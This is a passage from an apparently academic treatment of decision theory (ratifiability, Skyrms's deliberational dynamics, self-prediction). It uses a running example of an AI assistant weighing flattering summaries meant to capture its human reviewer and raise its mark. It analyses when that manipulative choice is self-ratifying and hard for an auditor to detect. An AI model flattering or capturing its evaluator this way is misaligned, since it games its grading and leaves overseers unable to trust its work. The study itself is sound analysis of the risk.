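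Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also uses the gap between deciding and performing. He argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem may be responding to the decision itself, which then causes both the prediction and the later act. An agent that evaluates its decision as well as its act should therefore take one box, on causal grounds. In his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey instead argues that Newcomb's problem is ill posed as a decision problem, because the probabilities it supplies already fix how likely the agent is to choose each act. In an ordinary decision, he says, the probability of each state given each act stays constant while the agent's probability for its own act changes, and this constancy marks the act as a cause. The assistant's beliefs meet this condition, because its probabilities of capture given each act stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever it predicts it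 will do. By this criterion, the assistant believes that flattery captures reviewers, and that belief is missing only from its planning rule.

### The causal version

The version that most later writers use brings causal judgements back in and drops the separate decision. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, give equivalent definitions. In the notation of the earlier sections,

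$$V(a'\mid a)=\sum_z P(z\mid a)\,u(a',z),$$

and $a$ is ratifiable when $V(a\mid a)\ge V(a'\mid a)$ for every $a'$. The supposed choice $a$ fixes how likely each state is. The agent then asks how every act, including $a$, would score with those probabilities held still. A fixed-evaluator agent that is certain it will do $a$ makes exactly this calculation.

Harper and Skyrms assume that the act does not influence the state, as in Newcomb's problem. The assistant's act does influence the state, but the formula does not represent that influence. Halpern (2018) points out in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that the definition requires only a probability distribution over states for each act. The definition therefore applies in the same way whether a predictor produces the correlation between act and state or the act produces it and the agent ignores this.

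Both of the assistant's acts are ratifiable. If it supposes that it will choose M, flattery scores 1.5 points more than honesty, and if it supposes H, honesty scores 2.5 points more than flattery. Flattering with probability 0.625 is also ratifiable, since both acts then score 5.2 and ratifiability requires only that nothing score higher. But this mixture is unstable. If the agent predicts that it will flatter with probability 0.63, M leads by 0.02, which gives it a reason to lean further towards M, and at 0.62 H leads by the same amount. Ratifiability does not distinguish this mixture from the one at 0.625 under the previous section's reversed payoffs, which is also ratifiable but stable, because a small drift makes the other act score higher and so corrects itself.

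Skyrms proves that if an act stays ratifiable for some stretch of deliberation right up to the moment of choice, and the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, then the act has the highest expected utility at that moment. Pursuing ratifiable acts is therefore safe by the agent's own standards. He also proves that an agent with a certain kind of self-knowledge can be sure now that it will choose an act that is ratifiable now. The agent must be about to receive some information (perhaps only from further thought), know that it will then maximise expected utility, and know what it will do in each case, including ties. The proof works because if an act M is the best response to each piece of information that would lead the agent to do M, it is also best given only that one of those pieces will arrive, which is the same as being best given that the agent will do M. This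 result doesn't rule out either of the assistant's acts.

### Equilibria with a forecaster

Ratifiable choices correspond to the Nash equilibria of a simple game. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of doing M, and a forecaster announces a probability $r$ that it will do M. The forecaster's penalty is the squared error, which is $(1-r)^2$ if the agent does M and $r^2$ if it does H. The announcement also sets the probability that the evaluator is captured, which is $0.1+0.8r$. The forecaster minimises its expected penalty by announcing $r=p$, so an equilibrium requires that $r=p$ and that $p$ is the agent's best response to the resulting capture probability. Both conditions hold at $p=r=0$, $p=r=0.625$ and $p=r=1$, the three ratifiable choices.

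The match depends on the squared penalty. If the forecaster instead had to name one act and earned a point for being right, it would be willing to mix only when the agent flattered half the time, and the mixed equilibrium would no longer match. In a fixed-evaluator agent, the forecaster is the agent's own model of itself. The reviewer isn't a player, because she has no aims in the example and only reacts.

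The connection extends to games with several real players. Skyrms shows that when all the players know that each will choose rationally, each expects to make a ratifiable choice. The result is what Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium, in which private information can link the players' choices. If the players also share the same probabilities and already know their own choices, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

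If the agent has two acts and may mix them, some ratifiable choice always exists. Let $D(p)$ be the advantage of M at self-prediction $p$. If $D(0)\le 0$, then H is ratifiable, and if $D(1)\ge 0$, then M is. If neither holds, $D$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero at some $p$ in between, and the mixture at that $p$ is ratifiable. For any finite number of acts, Halpern maps each mixture to the set of best responses to the state it implies and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an approach that resembles John Nash's argument for equilibria. The optimal distributions that Taylor and Olah defined for ignoring a channel of influence are the same as ratifiable mixtures.

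Sometimes no pure act is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, the self-frustrating case described earlier. In the original version, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the traveller is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Harper assigns −100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve. If the traveller supposes that he will stay, staying is worth nearly −100 and leaving nearly 0. If he supposes that he will leave, the values are reversed. An even mixture of the two acts is ratifiable and worth −50.

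Self-knowledge can be impossible in such cases. Skyrms describes a Mean Demon that predicts which of two acts the agent will do and sets the agent's losses accordingly. The agent loses 50 if it does the first act as predicted, 100 if it does the second as predicted, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, so no agent can know both that it will maximise expected utility and how it will break ties. An agent that doesn't know how it will break ties can be consistent, but only if it gives the first act a probability of exactly 2/3.

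### Doubts about mixtures

The existence of a ratifiable choice therefore depends on mixtures. Halpern points out that this requires randomising to cost nothing and the choice to randomise to carry no evidence of its own. In his example of how the second condition can fail, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose, but puts the money in the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. Choosing red suggests that the money is in the blue box, while choosing blue or randomising suggests that it is in the red one, so no choice is ratifiable. Charging players any amount for randomising in rock-paper-scissors also leaves the game without an equilibrium, because a player could always avoid the charge by picking one of the best replies without randomising.

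A predictor might also foresee how the coin will land. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that the mixed answer then becomes implausible. A later article, *Death in Damascus*, reports an objection Eliezer Yudkowsky put to the philosopher James Joyce. When the traveller chooses a city, he can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. An agent that has settled on the even mixture puts its odds of survival at even, so it values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it, although Death will almost certainly be waiting wherever the agent goes. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixture the traveller adopts but not its outcome. On that assumption, the traveller does survive half the time, and the ticket is a good purchase.

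This assumption matters much more in a case from Reed Richter that Harper discusses. Two partners each choose a first or a second act. Both get 10 if both choose the first, 100 if they choose differently, and −1000 if both choose the second. Each expects the other to choose as he does. The only ratifiable option is to choose the first act with probability 0.9244. Harper values this option at 16.8, assuming that the partners use the same mixture but randomise separately. If their final acts also matched, the mixture would be worth about −66, while choosing the first act would guarantee 10.

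The reviewer in the running example responds to the particular summary in front of her, like a Death who sees how the coin lands. As in the case with reversed payoffs, the assistant therefore misjudges its average mark at the mixture. It estimates 5.2, but the average would be about 6.1. The mixture is still ratifiable because the test uses only the agent's estimate.

### When the ratifiable choice looks wrong

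One ratifiable option can be worse than another. Skyrms's Nice Demon predicts the agent's act and, if the agent does as predicted, gives it 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent that starts out 90% sure of the first act values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so it takes the first and receives 1, though it would have received 2 had it started out expecting the second act. The assistant is in the same position, except that the higher mark goes to the act its designer wants to prevent.

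With three options, the requirement can seem to lead to a foolish choice. Skyrms imagines three shells and a very good predictor. If the predictor expects the agent to take shell 1, it puts ten cents there and nothing under the others. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. An agent that supposes it will take shell 2 would rather have shell 3, and one that supposes it will take shell 3 would rather have shell 2, so the only ratifiable pure choice is shell 1, with its ten cents. Harper replies that choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and each of those shells is then worth about $73. Shell 1 looks best only to an agent more than 99.8% sure that the predictor expected it.

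A designer who looked only at pure acts could make the corresponding mistake about an assistant. Suppose the assistant has two styles of flattery, and each makes the reviewer more susceptible to the other. Honesty might then be the only ratifiable pure act, but alternating between the two styles might also be ratifiable.

Harper's reply fails where mixtures aren't available. Skyrms credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with similar cases. The philosopher Andy Egan used one in which cigarette smokers would probably do better with cigars and cigar smokers with cigarettes, but both would suffer from quitting. Abstaining is ratifiable because those who abstain do best to abstain, but an agent inclined to smoke either one has no reason to abstain. The evidence in this case has to come from the final choice, because if an early inclination were enough, the agent could notice that it leaned towards cigars and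 pick cigarettes.

Egan's better-known cases have two options. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes the Psychopath Button, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, would hate to die, and is confident that only a psychopath would press. Since he thinks he is probably not a psychopath, under CDT he should press. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. It is not ratifiable, because deciding to press would suggest to Paul that he is a psychopath and that pressing would kill him. Refraining isn't ratifiable either, because deciding to refrain would reassure him that pressing was safe.

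In Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary gets 10 if she shoots Alfred and hits, −10 if she shoots and misses, and 0 if she doesn't shoot. She thinks a shot would probably hit, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. For illustration, let the probability that a shot would hit be 0.1 given that she shoots and 0.7 given that she doesn't. Shooting is then worth −8 on the supposition that she shoots and 4 on the supposition that she refrains, so neither pure act is ratifiable. If mixing carries no extra evidence about her aim, the ratifiable choice is to shoot with probability 1/3, which would hardly satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition that she shouldn't shoot at all.

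Philosophers disagree about what these cases show. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan judges CDT's advice by a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses, though he accepts that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts and that this is a problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, holds that these cases give no reason to reject CDT to anyone whom Newcomb's problem hasn't already turned against it. Whoever is right, the reversed version of the running example has the same form as Egan's two-option cases, because each act undermines the belief that made it seem best.

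### A requirement, a tie-breaker or a matter of degree

Harper treats ratifiability as a requirement, so the agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility by its present beliefs. He accepts that this will sometimes rule out the option that currently looks best, because committing to an unratifiable act produces evidence that the commitment is a mistake. When no option is ratifiable, he calls the case pathological and is content for the theory to give no recommendation.

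Halpern doesn't consider a penalty for randomising pathological, since randomising takes mental effort. He agrees with Joyce that the agent should follow ordinary CDT and accept any regret that follows. Skyrms similarly advises that when no option is ratifiable, an agent that sees the problem coming may as well choose what looks best now. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also defends ordinary CDT against Egan's cases. A weaker proposal would use ratifiability only to break ties between acts that look equally good.

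These views give the same result for the assistant. M and H both pass Harper's filter, so under his rule the choice still depends on the current self-prediction, as it does under plain maximisation. Using the test as a tie-breaker doesn't help either, because the two acts tie only at 0.625 and both are ratifiable.

The result changes if ratifiability comes in degrees, as Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* (2022) proposes, because one unratifiable option can then be preferable to another. A simple measure is how far an act leads or trails its best rival, supposing the agent chooses it. Pressing the psychopath button then trails by the difference between living and dying, while refraining trails only by the benefit of a world without psychopaths. Refraining therefore ranks higher, as Egan thinks it should. With the numbers above, Mary should also refrain, since shooting trails by 8 and refraining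 by 4.

By the same measure, the honest summary beats the flattering one, because honesty leads by 2.5 on the supposition of H and flattery leads by only 1.5 on the supposition of M. This is encouraging, but it depends entirely on the payoffs. If a captured reviewer gave a flattering summary 10 points instead of 8, flattery would lead by 3.3 on the supposition of M, and honesty would lead by only 2.3 on the supposition of H. The probability that flattery captures her would be 0.9 with either payoff.

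### Ratifying a manipulation

When the act really has no influence on the state, as in Newcomb's problem, ratifiability is reasonable to want. An agent that takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 can still truthfully say that taking one would have left it with nothing. The flattering assistant can't say anything like this, because it misjudges the honest summary it passed up, putting it at 5.8 instead of 4.2.

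The honest assistant approves of its own choice because of a bigger error. It values flattery at 1.7 because it assumes the reviewer would have stayed as sound as she is under honesty, but flattery would have brought 7.3. If the deleted link between the agent's act and the reviewer's state were restored, M would be the only ratifiable act. Honesty is ratifiable only because the agent ignores its own influence, and the same omission lets it ratify manipulation without counting the reviewer's capture as an effect of its own act. An auditor could therefore confirm that the flattering assistant predicts its own conduct and its mark correctly, and would make the same choice again, and still have no evidence that the reviewer is sound.

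## How does deliberation carry the agent from its starting belief to an equilibrium?

The assistant in the running example has three ratifiable choices: honesty, flattery and the mixture at 0.625. An undecided assistant starts from a different self-prediction, perhaps 0.5, and the ratifiability test doesn't determine which of the three it will reach. Skyrms modelled how an agent reaches such a choice in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), which uses the same process to connect individual choice with game theory.

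### Skyrms's model

An undecided agent has a probability for each act it might choose. If it had to stop thinking now, those probabilities would describe what it does, so its present state has an expected utility of its own,

$$SQ=\sum_i p_i\,V(A_i),$$

which Skyrms calls the status quo. A round of deliberation then goes as follows.

1. The agent computes the expected utility of each act from its current estimate of the evaluator's state.
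2. It shifts probability towards the acts that do better than the status quo.
3. It revises its estimate of the evaluator's state to fit the new self-prediction, and begins again.

A self-prediction that another round would leave unchanged is a deliberational equilibrium.

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains Skyrms's view that an agent would be incoherent to settle on whichever act looks best in the first round if more thinking has no downside and the agent sees any chance that it would change the decision.

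For the second step, Skyrms allows any rule that raises an act's probability only if that act beats the status quo, and that raises the total probability of all the acts that do. He says such a rule "seeks the good". All such rules have the same equilibria, the states where no act beats the status quo. For the assistant, these are the self-predictions 0, 0.625 and 1.

The book concentrates on two rules. The Nash map adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium:

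$$p_i'=\frac{k\,p_i+\mathrm{cov}(A_i)}{k+\sum_j \mathrm{cov}(A_j)},\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\max\big(V(A)-SQ,\,0\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(A)$, the covetability of an act, is the amount by which the act beats the status quo. $k$ is an index of caution, and a larger $k$ makes the agent change its mind more slowly.

The Darwin map comes from evolutionary game theory, where its usual name is the replicator dynamic. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, works through several examples of it. Each act's probability grows or shrinks according to how the act compares with the average:

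$$p_i'=p_i\,\frac{V(A_i)}{SQ}.$$

This requires positive utilities, because with negative ones the map would favour the worse act.

### Two basins

If the assistant starts at $p = 0.5$, its capture estimate is also 0.5, so M is worth 4.5, H is worth 5.0 and the status quo is worth 4.75. The Darwin map lowers $p$ to 0.5 × 4.5 / 4.75 = 0.474. The assistant now thinks the reviewer is less likely to be captured, which lowers M's value more than H's, and the next round lowers $p$ to 0.441. If the assistant starts at 0.70 instead, M is worth 5.62 and the status quo is worth 5.53, so $p$ rises to 0.711. The table shows ten rounds from both starting points, and from two starting points under the reversed payoffs, where each act undermines the belief that favours it.

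| Round | Running example, from 0.50 | Running example, from 0.70 | Reversed payoffs, from 0.50 | Reversed payoffs, from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.711 | 0.526 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.724 | 0.547 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 0.738 | 0.562 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.354 | 0.753 | 0.575 | 0.824 |
| 6 | 0.234 | 0.787 | 0.592 | 0.784 |
| 8 | 0.106 | 0.824 | 0.603 | 0.746 |
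| 10 | 0.028 | 0.861 | 0.611 | 0.715 |

The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. In the running example, every start below 0.625 leads to honesty and every start above it leads to flattery. An assistant that starts at exactly 0.625 stays there. Near that point, each round increases the distance from it by about 18%, so an assistant that starts at 0.63 takes about seventeen rounds to reach 0.70.

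Seeking the good does not guarantee that the agent's prospects improve. From a starting belief of 0.5, the value of the status quo falls from 4.75 to 4.2, because as the assistant comes to expect that it will be honest, it also expects a stricter reviewer. From 0.7, the value rises from 5.53 to 7.3. In each round, the agent compares acts only with the status quo, so it never compares the two equilibria.

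Skyrms later tried a rule closer to ordinary learning, which Harper also describes. The agent treats each round as a trial and counts the act that currently looks best as having occurred once. With two acts and no earlier evidence, $p$ starts at 1/2. Honesty looks best in every round, so $p$ falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5. The assistant approaches the same equilibrium as under the earlier rule, but at a different pace.

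With the reversed payoffs, deliberation moves $p$ towards the mixture at 0.625 from both sides. The Darwin map gets there gradually, but the Nash map can overshoot. With $k = 1$, it takes an assistant from 0.70 down to 0.579 before $p$ climbs back towards the mixture. With $k = 0.3$, the adjustments are so large that $p$ never settles and ends up swinging between about 0.24 and 0.84. Brad Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous deliberation always converges in Death in Damascus if it seeks the good, whereas deliberation in separate rounds may oscillate unless the adjustments shrink over time.

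The Darwin map cannot move an agent that starts out certain, because it multiplies each act's present probability and an act with probability zero stays at zero. With the reversed payoffs, an assistant that is certain of its honesty would stay certain, although flattery would score 2.5 points more. The Nash map would move it away from that certainty. Pacuit reports that Skyrms defends the Darwin map's behaviour on the grounds that someone who is absolutely sure what they will do has no need to deliberate.

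### Deciding on all the evidence

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) turns this model into a requirement of rationality. His maxim, named after Edith Piaf, is that a rational agent should not foreseeably regret its decision. He illustrates it with a version of the Psychopath Button. Johnny gets 10 if he pushes the button and isn't a psychopath, −100 if he pushes and is one, and 0 if he doesn't push. He thinks there is a 1% chance he is a psychopath, so pushing is worth 8.9. But he thinks the chance is 90% if he pushes. Once he is sure that he will push, pushing is worth −89, and he regrets his decision before carrying it out.

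Arntzenius proposes that Johnny should raise his probability of pushing only a little, revise his opinion of himself, and recalculate. The process stops when pushing and refraining are equally good, which happens when Johnny thinks there is a one in eleven chance that he is a psychopath and his probability of pushing is about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but at those figures pushing would still be better by one point.) He adds that an ideally rational person would hold the equilibrium beliefs all along, and that the rounds of deliberation mainly help to show that such beliefs exist.

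James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion from a principle about evidence that he calls Full Information. According to Armendt's account of Joyce's 2012 and 2018 papers, the principle requires an agent to gather any free information relevant to a decision before making it. The agent's own inclination counts as such information, because leaning towards Aleppo is evidence that Death will be there. On this view, the values an agent calculates during deliberation are provisional, and it should act only when its beliefs reflect all the evidence its deliberation provides.

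Full Information does not protect the designer from self-fulfilling manipulation. An assistant that starts at 0.70 and fully updates on the evidence of its own inclination will become certain that it will flatter. More thorough deliberation only brings the assistant closer to the equilibrium of whichever basin it started in.

### Acting at a mixed equilibrium

When deliberation ends at a mixture, the remaining acts are equally good, and the agent still has to do something. Arntzenius tentatively takes a mixed decision to be just the probabilities an agent has for its own acts when rational deliberation ends. He admits it is odd that decision theory would then evaluate those probabilities without determining which act is rational. He rejects the reading on which the agent chooses with a randomising device, because people seldom have one, and giving them one would change the problem by adding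 an act for each setting of the device.

Joyce would let the agent break the tie however it likes. Armendt turns this into a practical rule. The exact equilibrium of an asymmetric problem is hard to find, but after a couple of rounds of deliberation the agent can usually tell that it is heading for a tie. It can then "just pick" without working out the probabilities. With more than two options, it may need further help to rule out those that would not survive to equilibrium.

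Gallow objects that a permission is not genuine if it disappears once someone uses it. With the reversed payoffs, the assistant may do either act at 0.625, but if it picks flattery, its self-prediction rises to 1 and honesty becomes better by 1.5. If it picks honesty, flattery becomes better by 2.5. In the original example, whichever act the assistant picks at 0.625 becomes the better one, so it does not regret its choice. That is worse for the designer, because an arbitrary tie-break then decides whether the reviewer will probably be captured.

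Other critics doubt the mixtures themselves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal, also defended by David Wallace, calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many of the cases it was meant to solve. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Schwarz considers a variant of Death in Damascus that punishes the traveller for ending deliberation undecided. Neither pure act is ratifiable there either, and Schwarz isn't sure what the traveller should do. Arntzenius's proof that an equilibrium exists does not cover a penalty that applies suddenly to any undecided state, because it assumes that beliefs respond continuously. Arntzenius thinks it plausible that no physical predictor could respond in jumps.

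Deliberate randomising makes more sense in a setting from Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the player's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, players then can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation, and even CDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, a player may do best to choose at random. Neal also examines Newcomb insurance, a variant with a sequence of decisions. CDT can be unstable there too, but he concludes that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

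### A safe option that deliberation discards

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater problem tests whether deliberation ends in a sensible state. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if it expected the agent to take A, $100 in box A if it expected the agent to take B, and $50 in each box if it expected the agent to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope.

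*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) shows that Skyrms's dynamics lead the agent away from the envelope. The boxes are worth $50 on average whatever the agent believes, so at least one of them always looks better than the envelope. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three options and trusts the predictor completely, the Darwin map lowers the probability of taking the envelope from 0.333 to 0.286 in the first round, to 0.242 in the second, and eventually to zero. The agent ends up undecided between two boxes that it values at $50 each, although people who take a box can expect less than $40.

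Solomon suggests that risk aversion explains the preference for the envelope. He uses a version of CDT, adapted from Lara Buchak's theory, in which the agent starts from an act's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better, for example by squaring the probability. If the agent thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely for each box, it values a box at $31.25 and the envelope at $40. Solomon finds that a risk-averse agent can stay with the envelope even if it deliberates in rounds. He leaves open whether such risk aversion is rational or only explains a mistaken intuition.

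The same squaring makes the assistant more reluctant to flatter, because flattery has the worse outcome when the reviewer is sound. M is now worth $1+7q^2$ and H is worth $4+2q^2$, so flattery looks better only when $q$ exceeds about 0.775. This raises the self-prediction threshold from 0.625 to about 0.84, so an assistant that starts at 0.70 would now become honest. But an assistant that is certain it will flatter still values flattery at 6.67 and honesty at 5.62, so the manipulative equilibrium remains.

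### The starting point and the rule

Where the agent ends up depends on where it starts, and the model does not justify any starting point. Harper presses this objection with a game in which player 1 can take a safe act worth 0.6, go left, or go right. If player 1 goes left or right, player 2 moves next without seeing which of the two it was. Depending on player 2's move, left pays player 1 either 1 or 0, and right pays either 0.8 or 0.2. If both players start with equal probabilities, left and right are each worth 0.5, so the Darwin map raises the probability of the safe act from 0.333 to 0.375 and eventually to 1.

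Harper argues that reasoning about the game gives a better answer. Going right makes no sense for player 1, because player 2's best reply would leave him with 0.2. If player 2 finds that it is her move, she should therefore infer that player 1 went left, and her best reply to that gives him the full payoff of 1. The dynamics don't capture this reasoning because both players start out indifferent. Theorists could rule out the even start as unreasonable, but Harper points out that they would then be using reasoning about the game to choose the initial probabilities, which is closer to the classical approach.

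A starting belief of 0.5 leads the assistant to honesty with the current payoffs. If a captured reviewer gave flattery more than 9 points, the threshold would fall below 0.5 and the same starting belief would no longer lead to honesty. So a starting belief of 0.5 isn't necessarily safe just because it is called neutral.

The choice of rule matters less, as long as there are only two acts. When $p$ is below 0.625, honesty is the only act that beats the status quo, so every rule that seeks the good lowers $p$, which increases honesty's lead. Above 0.625, the reverse happens. The Nash and Darwin maps therefore divide the starting points in the same way, although they move at different speeds. These speeds are partly arbitrary, since adding ten points to every mark would leave the preferences unchanged, but the Darwin map's first step from 0.5 would reach only 0.492.

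With three acts, the outcome can depend on the deliberation rule. Suppose that the assistant can also hand in a blank page, which scores nothing and leaves the reviewer captured with probability 0.1. It starts with probabilities of 0.5 for flattery, 0.2 for honesty and 0.3 for the blank page. Flattery is then worth 4.5, honesty 5.0 and the status quo 3.25. The Darwin map eliminates the blank page at once and divides its probability between the other acts roughly in proportion to their existing probabilities. The probability of flattery rises to 0.69, which is above the threshold, so the assistant ends up flattering. The Nash map with $k = 1$ gives weight to acts according to their lead over the status quo, however unlikely they were before. It lowers the probability of flattery to 0.44 and raises that of honesty to 0.49, and the assistant ends up honest. The outcomes differ even though both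 maps seek the good and have the same equilibria in which no act beats the status quo.

Simon Huttegger designed a model of deliberation to bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) similarly finds that the result in Death in Damascus depends on how one specifies the model's dynamics.

### Stopping early

Real agents have limited time. Armendt thinks that CDT doesn't need to require agents to reach equilibrium. At each moment it recommends the act that looks best given the agent's current beliefs, and if deliberation stops there because the agent is tired or interrupted, that act is the rational one. When thinking takes time or effort, the agent also has to compare the value of acting now with the value of thinking further. Joyce would agree that stopping can be justified if further thinking would take too much time or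 effort, and Armendt sees no great conflict between the two accounts.

Harper objects that the Darwin map wastes time. In one of his examples, player 2's reply is settled after a single round, so player 1 has nothing more to learn. Yet the probability of player 1's best act rises slowly, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and is only 0.995 after eight rounds. Harper concludes that the model needs a rule for taking a shortcut when further rounds bring no new information.

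In the running example, if the assistant always does what currently looks best, the round at which it stops deliberating makes no difference. It would be honest from a start of 0.5 and flatter from a start of 0.70. Stopping early does matter if the assistant instead chooses at random, with the probabilities in its current self-prediction. After four rounds from 0.5, it would still flatter about 35% of the time, although longer deliberation would have made it honest. To predict what such an agent will do, a designer therefore needs to know both which basin it is in and how it turns its beliefs into an act.

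### Structural stability

Structural stability is a property of the whole deliberation process, not of a single equilibrium. A process is structurally stable if small changes to its rules or payoffs leave its general pattern intact, including the number of equilibria and which of them attract nearby beliefs. In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020) argue that when a decision problem lacks structural stability, its description leaves some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined.

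Lauro and Huttegger use this to answer Hare and Hedden's argument against CDT about Decision Dependence (the way CDT's advice can vary with what the agent predicts it will do). They contend that decision instability and structural instability together undermine the argument. The running example is structurally stable, so their reply does not remove the dependence there. Honesty leads by 2.5 at one end and flattery by 1.5 at the other, so a small change in the marks would move the threshold but leave both basins in place.

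At the edge of the range in which both outcomes are stable, small changes in the marks can change the pattern. If a captured reviewer gave flattery only a third of a point more than honesty, an assistant certain that it would flatter would rate the two acts equally. With a slightly larger gap, deliberation would lead to flattery from a small range of starting beliefs, but with a slightly smaller gap, flattery would not be an equilibrium. A designer who estimated the marks to the nearest half point could not tell which case applied.

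Lonely CDT gives a more extreme result when a single node represents the whole reviewer. The assistant is then indifferent between summaries, so every self-prediction is an equilibrium. Any constant bonus for flattery, however small, such as saved effort, would remove that indifference and lead every undecided assistant to flatter with certainty.

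## Can the agent know its own inclination, and does knowing it help?

In Skyrms's model, an agent has a probability for each act it might choose and revises those probabilities as it deliberates. Some philosophers deny that an agent should have such probabilities while it is deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, a fixed-evaluator agent has no usable prediction of its own choice from which to estimate the evaluator's state.

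### Betting on one's own act

Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*. On the weak version, an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, it gives them no probabilities at all. Even the weak version affects the running example, because in both stable outcomes the agent is certain what it will choose. Its defenders could reply that an agent that has reached one of these outcomes is no longer deliberating.

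Wolfgang Spohn gave one argument for the strong version in 1977. Theorists often measure probabilities by bets. If someone would either buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains, they give rain a probability of 0.7. Only the ratio of price to prize matters. Spohn pointed out that when people bet on their own acts, the size of the bet matters too. Suppose the assistant values flattery at 4.5 and honesty at 5.0, and someone offers it a bet that stakes 9 points and returns 10 if it flatters. The bet raises the value of flattering to 5.5, so the assistant should take it and flatter. A bet that stakes 0.9 and returns 1 has the same ratio but raises the value only to 4.6, so the assistant should refuse it and be honest. Since no ratio separates the bets it would accept from those it would refuse, Spohn concludes that it has no probability for its own act.

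Levi has the agent choose an act and a bet together. If honesty is the better act, the assistant can be honest and bet on its honesty, and it will lose nothing even if the bet costs as much as it pays. Its betting rate for honesty is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the assistant is certain that it will be honest. But Levi also holds that an act is available to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Flattery would then not be an option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) rejects probabilities for the agent's own acts. Levi allows that an agent could have them without contradicting itself, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn argues more simply for much the same conclusion, on the grounds that an agent chooses the act it likes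 best, however probable that act was.

### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Rabinowicz agrees that an agent has no betting rate for an act it is deliberating about, but he attributes this to the betting test. Offering the agent a bet gives it a new reason to act, which changes the probability that the bet should measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an everyday example. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he would lie awake worrying about it.

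Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the agent's choice. The agent commits to taking one side of a bet on its own act, at a stated price, without knowing whether it will be the buyer or the seller. If it has no idea which, the commitment gives it no reason to favour either act. An agent that judges options by their worst expected value would accept only a price that matches its probability for the act. If that probability were 0.7 and the bet paid 10, the price would be 7. The bet shows that probabilities for one's own acts make sense, but Rabinowicz admits that complete uncertainty about which side one will take is rare, so the bet is not a practical way to measure them.

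He replies to Levi that someone may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Similarly, an agent that doubts it will be honest should not pay as much as the prize for a bet on its honesty. Levi answers that the agent in his example controls both the bet and the act, so it has no such doubt.

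Hájek questions other steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, and even if it is, it may still have to work out which act is the rational one. He also argues that if an agent can't have probabilities for its own acts, it can't have them for events that depend on those acts. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Other people can estimate what he will do, and he has better evidence than they do, including slight inclinations that only he can detect.

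Against the claim that these probabilities have no use, Rabinowicz notes that an agent can use them to decide which options deserve less thought. Hájek adds that CDT itself seems to need them when an agent's acts are correlated with the causal facts. In Death in Damascus, for example, the traveller cannot estimate how likely Death is to be in Aleppo without some idea of how likely they are to go there themselves.

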